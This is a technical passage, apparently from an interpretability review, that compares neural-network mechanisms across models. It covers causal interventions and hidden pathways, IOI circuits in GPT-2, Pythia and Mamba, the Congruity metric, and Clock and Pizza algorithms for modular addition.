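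Yet the network still computes its answer by adding b and c first. Copying b into a unit whose output is never used lets the network pass a test that Q provably fails. Since the swap needs only a rotation, MAS could also exchange a + b between this network and P, so naming the variable is no longer enough to distinguish the two networks.

Deleting the idle unit does not distinguish the enlarged Q from R. In the enlarged Q, the answers stay the same but the alignment disappears, which suggests that a + b played no part in the computation. The same happens in R, because its second unit is also idle and we can't recover a + b without it. If the networks are linear, there may be no fact that makes a + b genuine in R and spurious in the enlarged Q, unless we also consider how each network computes the units and which axes matter. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under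 intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

### Activity outside the natural range

Swaps can also put a network into states that no real input produces. Suppose we take P's total of 30 for the source (10, 10, 10) and transfer it into Q, running on the base (1, 1, 1). Q's layer changes from (1, 2) to (14.5, 15.5). The output is correct, but no real input could set Q's first unit to 14.5, because that unit holds a, which is never greater than 10.

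This is harmless in Q because its output is just the sum of the two units. But suppose Q also has a unit like the one we added to P earlier, which is inactive on every real input but adds any excess of a over 10 to the output. After the swap, this unit adds 4.5 and the network outputs 34.5. Q would then fail the test because of a unit it never normally uses.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such a part a *hidden pathway* in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Hidden pathways can also make a swap succeed when it should not. In one of their examples, a small network recognises class A when at least one of three units switches on. Real examples of class A use the first or second unit, and no real example of either class uses the third. To turn class B into class A, the researchers add the average difference between the classes to the network's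 activity. For one of the two class B inputs, the network then answers "A" only because the third unit has switched on. The intervention therefore gives the expected answer without showing how the network normally recognises class A.

Such departures from the natural range are hard to avoid. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a circle. Combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost point gives a state outside the circle, about 1.4 times its radius from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of single units will produce a state outside the natural range for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the units' axes. P's middle layer has this box shape because every possible value of a + b can occur with every value of c, so swapping its partial sum never leaves the natural range.

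Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on real models: adding average differences, replacing activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the version of DAS used on Alpaca. All three moved the activity further from its natural distribution than ordinary variation would explain. They don't conclude that earlier results were wrong. A departure in a direction that the later layers ignore doesn't undermine a claim about what those layers compute as a whole, though it may affect a claim about the individual steps. Other departures can go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of their example, the same intervention gives the expected answer in one context and a third, unrelated answer in another.

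As a partial remedy, they add to DAS a penalty that Grant first developed for MAS. The penalty compares the activity after a swap with the average natural activity on inputs where the variables actually have the intended values. For P's swap, these would be inputs with a + b = 9 and c = 3, such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3). In the DAS experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, a small penalty reduced the departure from natural activity without lowering the IIA.

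On an artificial task, they compared DAS trained only on the network's answers with DAS trained only on a version of the penalty. Training on the penalty reduced the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99% for both. It also produced an alignment that transferred better to classes left out of training. High IIA alone therefore did not show that one alignment would generalise less well than the other.

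Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions move the activity in directions that affect later layers, and repeating the interventions in different contexts. They caution that a smaller departure doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. This check also wouldn't have caught the parasite feature in Q, because the layer's activity after that swap was (6.94, 5, 20.59), almost exactly its natural state for the inputs 7, 2 and 3.

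## Comparing circuits built from different parts

Most of the earlier tests pair up units, features or layers, and interchange interventions need someone to write down an algorithm first. Pairing is difficult when two networks differ in size or design. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16, so well over half of the larger model's heads can't be matched one-to-one with heads in the smaller one. Some language models have no attention heads to pair.

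Rai and colleagues ask two questions about whether circuits recur. The first is whether models produce a behaviour with similar circuits, and the second is whether individual components have the same specialised function in each model. Researchers tend to use the second question to answer the first. They describe each component by its role, then check whether the same roles connect in the same order.

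### Describing a circuit by the roles of its heads

The standard example is *indirect-object identification* (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". It can do this by finding the name that appears twice, ruling it out and copying the other name.

A transformer keeps separate activations for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and *attention heads* carry information from one token's position to another's. A head gives every earlier position a weight and copies more from positions with larger weights, which it is said to "attend to". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does the IOI task, and sorted the heads involved into roles:

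1. *Duplicate-token heads* and *induction heads* respond to the second "John" and mark it as a repeat.
2. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers later heads' attention to "John".
3. *Name-mover heads* attend to names and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. With less attention on "John", they mostly copy "Mary".

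A further group, the *negative name movers*, lowers the scores of the names it attends to.

The evidence for these roles comes from *path patching*. Researchers run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". They then repeat the original run, but replace one head's output with its output from the altered run. They hold the other heads at their original values, except for a chosen receiver, such as the name movers. They then measure the change in the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John". Researchers start with the heads that affect the answer directly, then work backwards to the heads that affect those.

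We can also describe P by the roles of its units. One unit adds two inputs, another carries the third, and the output adds the results. The version of P with eleven copies of c fits this description, because any number of units can share a role. R doesn't fit, because each of its units mixes all three numbers. Q fits unless we say which two inputs the first unit adds, so the wording of a role sets the level of detail. Roles suit attention heads better than the units of P and R, because each head calculates its own attention weights with a non-linear function.

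### GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, using 1,000 sentences. They found every role that Kevin Wang and colleagues had described, working in the same order, and counted this as reproducing the circuit. They gave no score for how closely it matches the original. Their figure of 78% shared heads compares two tasks within GPT-2 medium, and such a percentage would be meaningless between models because different models have no heads in common.

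Their second task was also a good test of the heads' roles. The model had to name the colour of one of three objects, and it was right only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads and one negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours. If the heads played the same roles as in the IOI circuit, the name movers should then attend less to those colours. They did, and accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Roles first described in a smaller model had correctly predicted the effect of an intervention in a larger one, which is stronger evidence of a match than similar attention patterns.

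For the Pythia models, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used a more explicit criterion. At each of the circuit's three steps, they calculated:

share explained = effect of the heads with the expected role / effect of all heads on that step

A head counted as a name mover or a *copy-suppression head* (one that lowers the score of a repeated word) if it scored above 10% on a test of that behaviour. It counted as an S-inhibition head if altering its output shrank the logit difference, reduced the name movers' attention to the right name and increased their attention to the repeated one. Heads for the earliest step needed an above-average score for induction or duplicate-token behaviour, followed by a manual check.

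In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the share explained was above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer and generally above 50% for the other steps. A match by this criterion means that the known roles account for most of each step, but unclassified heads can still contribute a large minority. The study does not show how low a mismatch would score, because it has no null comparison, such as a model known to do the task in another way.

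In the strongest result, one of Pythia-160M's name movers took on that role after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and the shares explained stayed level. A test that paired individual heads would have counted this as a change of mechanism within a single training run. Larger models also tended to use more components for the task (the correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72), so a criterion based on roles has to ignore how many heads share each one.

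The table compares the roles across the models.

| Role | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the repeated name | Duplicate-token and induction heads | The same | The same, but Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads |
| Lowers attention to the repeated name | S-inhibition heads | The same | The same |
| Copies the other name | Name movers | The same | The same |
| Lowers the scores of names | Attends to both names and works against the right answer | Attends to the repeated name and helps | Lowers the repeated name and helps |

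In the last row, GPT-2 medium unexpectedly resembles Pythia more than it resembles GPT-2 small. Its negative name mover has a larger effect on the logit difference than any other head, and does what the copy-suppression heads do in Pythia. Apart from Pythia-160M's missing heads, all the models match on the first three roles, so GPT-2 small differs from the others only if we include the fourth.

### A transformer and a state-space model

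A *state-space model* processes text in order and carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next. Mamba, a widely used design, also has a short *convolution* that blends each token with the three before it, and the result updates the state. Mamba has no attention heads, so we can't look for roles defined by attention patterns.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, two models trained on the same texts. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

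| Pythia-160M's features compared with | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M's features | 0.74 |
| Features of a Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Features from retrained autoencoders on the same Pythia-160M | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation between features by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did, while single neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures. But Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match, which tends to raise its highest correlation. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Features with a broader theme usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

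The circuit comparison used a simpler task than IOI. In *induction*, a text contains token A followed by token B, and the model should predict B when A appears again. Transformers typically do this with two heads. The first, at B's position, attends to the previous token and records that B followed A. When A appears again, the second, called an induction head, attends to B and copies it.

Wang and colleagues traced Mamba's version by path patching. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the correct token's score by 8 to 10 points, while replacing it in any other layer never lowered the score by much more than 2. Within layer 17, the important input was at the token after B, where the convolution had combined A with B. Mamba therefore also stores the pair and looks it up when A appears again, but it writes the pair into its state one token later than a transformer would. Wang and colleagues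 call this the "off-by-one" motif and don't know why it arises.

The study concluded that the two designs implement the same induction algorithm because their circuit diagrams had the same steps, a comparison it acknowledges is qualitative. The match is convincing if the algorithm is described as "store the pair, then look it up", but the circuits differ in where they store the pair. For indirect object identification (IOI), the study includes only a preliminary analysis of Mamba, in which information about each name also entered the state one token late. It therefore remains open whether Mamba has counterparts of the S-inhibition heads and name movers.

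### Equivalence without a written algorithm

All three studies depended on people working out what each circuit does. Sun and Toneva propose a test that skips this step. They use "interpretation" for an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and "implementation" for any network that the interpretation describes correctly. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

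Two algorithms can share an implementation without being equivalent. Suppose P adds a and b first, Q adds b and c first, and we run them side by side in a single network and average their answers. Each algorithm describes this network if we ignore the half that runs the other. But P on its own implements only the first algorithm, so the two algorithms are not equivalent.

To allow for near matches, Sun and Toneva measure the distance between the two sets of implementations. They find the distance from each implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other set, then take the largest of these distances. This is the *Hausdorff distance*, and it is zero when the sets are the same.

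Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm. In place of the full sets, their algorithm, *Congruity*, uses samples. Sun and Toneva describe the intuition in their conference slides: if two models share an interpretation, suitable changes to one can make it look like the other. The procedure has six steps:

1. Set a running total s to 0. Repeat steps 2 to 5 n times.
2. Make two variants of the first network, h₁ and h₁*, by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
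3. Make two variants of the second network, h₂ and h₂*, in the same way.
4. Compare the hidden representations of h₁, h₁* and h₂. If h₁ is at least as close to h₁* as it is to h₂, add 1 to s.
5. Do the same from the other side: if h₂ is at least as close to h₂* as it is to h₁, add 1 to s.
6. Return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

The distance in steps 4 and 5 is the error of the best linear map between the two representations, in whichever direction that error is larger.

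If the networks share an interpretation, h₁* and h₂ should match h₁ equally well, so each comparison adds 1 to s about half the time. After ten rounds, or 20 comparisons, s is about 10 and the score is about 1. If the networks have different interpretations, variants of the same network are always closer to each other, so s is 20 and the score is 0. If 17 of the 20 comparisons add 1, the score is 1 − |1.7 − 1| = 0.3.

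For the IOI task, Sun and Toneva alter the outputs of the attention heads outside the circuit. They run the model on a sentence with the names swapped, record what these heads output, and insert those outputs into the run on the original sentence. The circuit still processes the original sentence.

P shows why the variants need to differ from each other. Both of its middle units affect the answer, so neither can be altered and every variant is P itself. The distance between variants is then zero, every comparison adds 1, and P scores 0 against a copy of itself. To fix this, we can give each network a spare middle unit that doesn't affect the output and fill it with numbers from unrelated inputs. P then scores about 1 with its copy, because each comparison comes out at random, and about 0 with Q, because no linear map turns one network's partial sums into the other's.

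R's output ignores its second unit, so R already has a spare. If we fill that unit with unrelated numbers, R's variants lose a + b and R scores about 0 with P, but if we leave it alone and add a separate spare, the score is about 1. The verdict therefore depends on which parts the researcher decides are outside the circuit. But altering unused parts is a good defence against parasite features. In the version of Q with an idle copy of b, this alteration erases the copy that let the network pass a test of a + b.

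### Calibration on six hand-built algorithms

Sun and Toneva calibrated Congruity on their six algorithms for checking a list of ten numbers, four based on sorting and two on counting. One of the sorting algorithms checks that neighbouring numbers in the sorted list all differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. One of the counting algorithms replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeats.

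They wrote each algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and compiled it into a transformer's weights. They then trained 100 new transformers per algorithm to respond to interventions as the compiled one did. These had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads per layer and 32 to 2,048 units in their internal representation. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

Implementations of the same algorithm scored high with each other despite these differences in size. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The 0.43 appears to be the average of all 16 scores among the four sorting algorithms, including each algorithm's score with itself. If those four self-scores are close to 1, the average between two different sorting algorithms is only about 0.24.

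This is good evidence that linear distances between representations can separate algorithms when we have a varied sample of implementations of each. It is weaker evidence for the version of Congruity that researchers would use on a language model, whose variants all come from one trained network and share its circuit.

### Tests on language models

The second experiment compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI, using 10 variants of each model and 200 sentences. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between models from different families.

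Sun and Toneva take this as a success because they read the earlier studies as showing that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models share another. The earlier studies support this grouping less clearly than the scores do. Tigges and colleagues found the same three main steps in Pythia that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, so 0.13 is too low if we judge by those steps. The clearest difference is in the heads that lower the scores of names, and it groups GPT-2 medium with Pythia. If we judge by this fourth role, the score between the GPT-2 models is too high.

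The result also has a simpler explanation. The Pythia models share their training data and general design, so any test that responds to a model's family would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, we would need two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that definitely use the same one. Two pairs broke the pattern with raised scores, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the name movers' representations may be similar.

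Sun and Toneva suggest studying Pythia-160M in place of Pythia-2.8B, which seems reasonable for understanding the overall algorithm. But Pythia-160M lacks the duplicate-token heads found in larger Pythia models, a difference that a high Congruity score did not reveal. A researcher who studied only the small model would therefore miss one of the large model's components.

The third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2. In one, the model labeled words by part of speech after seeing a few examples, such as "run" followed by "verb". In the other, it did ordinary next-token prediction on 100 sentences from web pages. Sun and Toneva expected the two tasks to be most alike for tokens that depend mainly on grammar.

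The baseline score, taken over all tokens, was 0.48. Articles and prepositions did not differ significantly from it. Sentence-ending punctuation and closing brackets or quotation marks scored significantly higher, with a medium effect size. Other punctuation and opening brackets also scored higher, but the effect was small.

The order of these results fits the prediction, though Sun and Toneva chose the grammatical groups by a rule of thumb. The baseline score between part-of-speech labelling and next-token prediction in general is 0.48, which is higher than the average score between sorting algorithms, yet few people would say that labelling and prediction use the same algorithm. A Congruity score therefore needs a baseline from the same setting, and a threshold chosen on one task may not work on another.

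### What the bounds establish

Sun and Toneva also prove an upper and a lower bound on the distance between two interpretations. The upper bound says that this distance is at most the sum of:

- the spread of each interpretation's implementations, meaning the distance between the two that are furthest apart
- the linear distance between the two networks' representations
- several slack terms

The slack terms account for the ways representations may be an imperfect guide. One measures how much the two networks' outputs differ, and another measures how much of a circuit's relevant activity can't be recovered from the representation. The remaining two, one for each network, measure the error of linear maps that predict the output from each layer and each layer from the output.

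Similar representations guarantee similar interpretations only if the slack is small and each interpretation has a narrow range of implementations. The bound is very weak for a vague interpretation such as "output a + b + c", because every correct adder implements it.

The lower bound works in the other direction, using the difference between representations to limit how similar the interpretations can be. The distance between the interpretations must be at least the distance between the representations minus the slack for the outputs and the linear maps, all divided by a number that grows with how sharply the representation responds to changes in the circuit.

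This lower bound is trivial because it is never above zero, and a distance can't be negative anyway. The bound subtracts slack from the distance between the representations, and one of the paper's own lemmas shows that this distance never exceeds the slack. This happens because the slack terms compare every layer with the output. If each network's layers are close to its output, and the two outputs are close to each other, the layers of the two networks must be close too.

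We can check this with P and Q. If a, b and c are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the middle layers are about 1 apart. But the total doesn't determine the partial sums in either layer, so each network has a slack of at least 1.15. Subtracting both slacks, at least 2.3 in total, from 1 makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative, even though P and Q clearly add in different orders. The case for treating a low Congruity score as a sign of different interpretations therefore depends on the experiments.

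### Choosing which parts to alter

Congruity doesn't require a written algorithm, but it does require knowing which parts a network uses. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general. Sun and Toneva reply that their method needs only a list of components that are individually unimportant, which existing scoring methods can find with little computation.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because parts that are unimportant one at a time may matter together. In the version of P with eleven copies of c, altering one copy changes only an eleventh of c's contribution to the answer. A researcher with a loose threshold might call every copy unimportant and then alter all eleven, which would remove c. Trained models may behave similarly. Tigges and colleagues suggest that performance stays stable when heads change roles partly because of *self-repair*, in which some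 heads compensate for the loss of others. Checking that the variants still do the task would catch the researcher's mistake.

Altering only the unused parts also keeps every variant close to the original network. The definition covers all implementations, including networks with different weights in the circuit itself, but the sample for a language model includes no such networks. Two networks could run the same algorithm and still get a low score if their circuits' representations are related non-linearly, because the distance would treat those representations as different. Sun and Toneva note that one could transform the representations before comparing them, but that adds another choice.

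The last step can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the first network's variants are almost identical, while the second network's variants differ more from each other than from the first network. Step 4 then always adds 1 and step 5 never does, so the total s equals n and the score is a perfect 1, even though step 4 distinguished the networks every time. Reporting the two comparisons separately would expose such cases.

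The choice of parts also sets the level of detail. When asked how anyone can know which level Congruity compares if nobody has interpreted the models, Sun and Toneva answer that it depends entirely on the alterations used to make the variants. They accept this because they can prove that a definition without a fixed level would be useless. If two interpretations counted as equivalent whenever they agreed at *some* level, any two networks with the same outputs would be equivalent, for three reasons:

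- We can always describe both networks as a single step from input to output. At that level, P and Q are identical.
- We can always build a larger network that contains both, like the one that runs P and Q side by side. Each of the originals is then a simplified description of the same network.
- If both circuits contain an unused variable, a sufficiently complicated formula can pack all the intermediate values of one circuit into the unused variable of the other, so that each becomes a relabelling of the other.

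The drawback is that one network can have several correct interpretations at different levels, and one interpretation can describe many networks. Sun and Toneva consider this necessary for any meaningful comparison. In practice, researchers have to alter both networks at a comparable level. This is straightforward for GPT-2 and Pythia, which both have attention heads, but a researcher comparing either with Mamba would first have to decide which of Mamba's parts to alter instead.

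## Worked example with networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

Researchers disagree about how much detail to use when comparing mechanisms, even for modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face), one of the simplest tasks in the field. Three papers studied the same kinds of network, including some of the same saved models, but reached opposite conclusions about whether the networks share a mechanism. A similar dispute arose over networks trained on group multiplication, where the task is to combine rearrangements of objects.

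In the main version of the clock-face task, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 58 and has to give the remainder of a + b after division by 59. For 40 and 30, the sum is 70, so the answer is 11. The network computes a score, called a *logit*, for each possible answer c and outputs the one with the highest logit.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Trained networks often start by placing the numbers on a circle. The number a goes to the point (cos wa, sin wa), where

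w = 2πk/59

and k is a whole number called the *frequency*. With k = 1, the numbers go round in order, as on a clock. With k = 17, each step from one number to the next covers 17/59 of a full turn, so the nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52. A network usually uses several circles at once, because two numbers that are close together on one are usually far apart on another.

The *Clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues found in small transformers, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points:

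cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = cos w(a + b)

sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb = sin w(a + b)

The network then compares the resulting point with the point for each candidate answer c, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products:

Clock logit = cos w(a + b − c)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second method, the *Pizza* algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points:

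midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both come to 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies on the opposite side, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum.

The network therefore has to double the angle. It can do this roughly with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. The midpoint's distance from the centre stays in the result as an extra factor:

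Pizza logit ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The factor is 1 when a and b are equal and shrinks as they move apart on the circle. On a clock face, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, as are 11 and 5. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish their sums. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but on every circle some pairs are close enough to opposite to reduce the factor to 0.03. Other circles can compensate, because those pairs are further from opposite on them.

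### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers. Model A had constant attention, so before its ReLU layer it could only add information from the two positions. Model B had ordinary learned attention, so it could also multiply that information.

"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measures. One, *gradient symmetricity*, is the cosine between a logit's gradient with respect to a's point and its gradient with respect to b's point. The Pizza formula depends only on the sum of the points, so the two gradients are equal. In the Clock formula, they point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), and the cosine between them averages zero over all pairs.

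*Distance irrelevance* is the typical variation in the logits of correct answers among pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b, divided by their variation over all pairs. It is low if the logits depend mainly on a − b.

| Measure | Exact Pizza formula | Model A | Model B | Exact Clock formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% | 0% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | Undefined |

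Model A is close to an exact Pizza on both measures. Model B is clearly different from Model A, but its gradient symmetricity is a third of the way from the Clock's to the Pizza's. The last entry is undefined because the Clock formula gives every correct answer a logit of 1, which leaves no variation to measure. Model B's 0.85 therefore reflects how the model departs from the formula.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced Model A's embeddings to one circle at a time and fitted both formulas to its logits. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance, and the Clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%. The Clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance even in the logits of an exact Pizza, so its fit here is not evidence that Model A partly implements the Clock. They reported these fits only for Model A.

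Reducing the embeddings also affected the models' accuracy differently. With one circle, Model A was right on 32.8% of pairs and failed at particular values of a − b, as expected from the extra factor, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B reached 100%.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with different mixtures of constant and learned attention. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. But a network's design did not fully determine its algorithm. After several tries, a network eight times as wide as Model B, with fully learned attention, met their definition of a Pizza. Another network with learned attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training, but the pattern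 later faded. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task placed the numbers on circles, and the Clock–Pizza comparison excluded the rest.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas follow one algorithm. The idea comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results.

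This doesn't work for 59, which is prime, but an approximate version does. A ReLU unit with frequency 17 that responds most strongly to 0 also responds strongly to 7 and 52, then to 14 and 45, because these are 0's neighbours on that circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*, after the cosets in the exact theorem, which here are sets of numbers with the same remainder. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different approximate coset, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

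A few random frequencies are provably enough to separate the right answer from the others. For modulus 59, five frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than a tenth of its own value. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. The number used also grew logarithmically in trained Clocks, Pizzas and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of ordinary layers without attention.

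The main evidence comes from the units' preactivations, the weighted sums they compute before applying ReLU. In the first layer of every design, most units' preactivations were close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the units with fitted waves, using more complicated ones for the later layers of transformers, accuracy stayed the same in a wide range of training settings.

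They compare the result to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which is the same algorithm whether a program stores its list of places to visit as a linked list or a queue. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features, so their claim is compatible with everything Zhong and colleagues measured.

However, the description may be too loose to be informative. The proof that units respond to approximate cosets applies to any unit with a wave-shaped response, so calling a unit's preferred inputs an approximate coset adds little once we know its response is wave-shaped. The algorithm does exclude some networks, such as an MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which uses about 29 frequencies for modulus 59, far more than the handful the algorithm calls for.

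### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made the stronger claim that the supposed Clocks and Pizzas also have the same first-layer representation. Moisescu-Pareja and McCracken led both studies, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

The argument starts from units of the form cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ shift the two waves. If the shifts are equal, we can rewrite the preactivation as

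(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

Every unit with this frequency is then a mixture of the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. These quantities fill a disc when plotted for all inputs. If the shifts vary independently, the units depend on four quantities, the coordinates of both points, and the representation is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

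The torus preserves a and b separately. The disc preserves which two numbers the network received but not their order, because the midpoint of a chord determines both endpoints. The circle in the Clock algorithm preserves only the sum of a and b.

The theorem rules out the Clock almost by assumption, because it assumes a wave in a plus a wave in b, which contains no products. The argument therefore depends on whether trained networks fit that assumption. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analyzed first-layer units that shared a frequency in a Pizza and a Clock published by Zhong and colleagues. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in both models, and both showed the disc. The same was true of MLP-Add, which adds the embeddings of a and b before its first layer. In MLP-Concat, which places the embeddings side by side, four dimensions each explained about 25% of the variance,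 as expected for a torus.

They then compared the shifts across many trained networks. A unit whose two shifts are equal responds most strongly when a = b, so they recorded where each unit's response peaked and the centre of mass of its response. The main text describes 703 networks "drawn from our four architectures", but the appendices twice give 703 as the number for each architecture, or 2,812 in total. The larger total seems more likely, since 703 doesn't divide evenly by four.

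The table gives the *maximum mean discrepancy* between the resulting distributions, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Pair | Peak | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.0237 | 0.0181 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| MLP-Add and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| MLP-Concat and learned attention | 0.172 | 0.195 |
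| MLP-Concat and MLP-Add | 0.289 | 0.261 |

The first row comes from a figure caption, but an appendix table gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same comparison. With either set of values, the two types of attention are much closer to each other than to MLP-Concat, the null comparison.

Every difference in the table is statistically significant, including the smallest (p = 0.0084 for the centre of mass), but a significance test can't decide whether networks share a mechanism. It only tests whether two distributions are identical. Networks with different designs almost certainly differ a little, and 20,000 sampled points from each distribution are enough to detect even a slight difference. The two types of attention also had different learning rates and regularisation, which could cause small differences. The size of the discrepancy is more useful, provided we know what size to expect. MLP-Concat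 gives the size for a clear mismatch, and comparing two batches of networks with the same design would give the size for a match.

Other measurements in the same paper are less favourable to the claim. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated gradient symmetricity for their own networks, using every combination of a, b and c. The discrepancy between the two types of attention was 0.775, more than half of the 1.347 between MLP-Add and MLP-Concat. Learned-attention networks covered a wide range, and neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separated the two types. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call MLP-Add and both attention designs nearly the same in the main text, but conclude in the appendix that the attention transformers are "far from vector addition".

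### Comparing shapes by their holes

For networks with up to three layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared *Betti numbers*, which count a shape's separate pieces, its loops and the hollow spaces it encloses.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Enclosed spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

They trained 100 networks for each design and depth. In the first layer, MLP-Add and both attention designs mostly had the Betti numbers of a disc, and MLP-Concat had those of a torus. Later layers had the Betti numbers of a disc or a circle, and the logits approximated a circle. The method classified some logits as discs, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

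Betti numbers don't change when a shape is stretched or bent, and they don't depend on which input lies at which point. The middle layers of P, Q and R each fill a flat patch, so all three have the Betti numbers of a disc. The network that starts by adding a and c has the same Betti numbers. The plots of the disc are better evidence of a shared mechanism because they also show that inputs with the same sum lie in corresponding places.

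Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that even MLP-Concat belongs with the others, because a disc is a linear projection of a torus. They ask whether universality might mean that networks learn either one universal shape or projections of it. That standard would be too permissive for the three adders. P's pair (a + b, c) and Q's pair (a, b + c) are both linear projections of (a, b, c), so P and Q would count as the same mechanism even though they compute different partial sums.

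### Multiplication in other groups

Modular addition is a special case of group multiplication. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set, subject to a few conditions. The integers from 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, called S5, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. In S5, unlike in modular addition, the order of the two elements can change the result.

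A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. (This is a different sense of "representation" from a layer's activations.) An *irreducible representation*, or *irrep*, is one that can't be broken down into smaller representations. For modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irrep made of rotations.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use irreps to multiply in any finite group:

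1. Turn the inputs a and b into matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices to get the matrix for the product ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply that matrix by the inverse of c's matrix and add up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c = ab.

For modular addition, step 3 gives 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm. In one closely studied S5 network, two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Calculating the logits from those two alone reduced the test loss by 70%.

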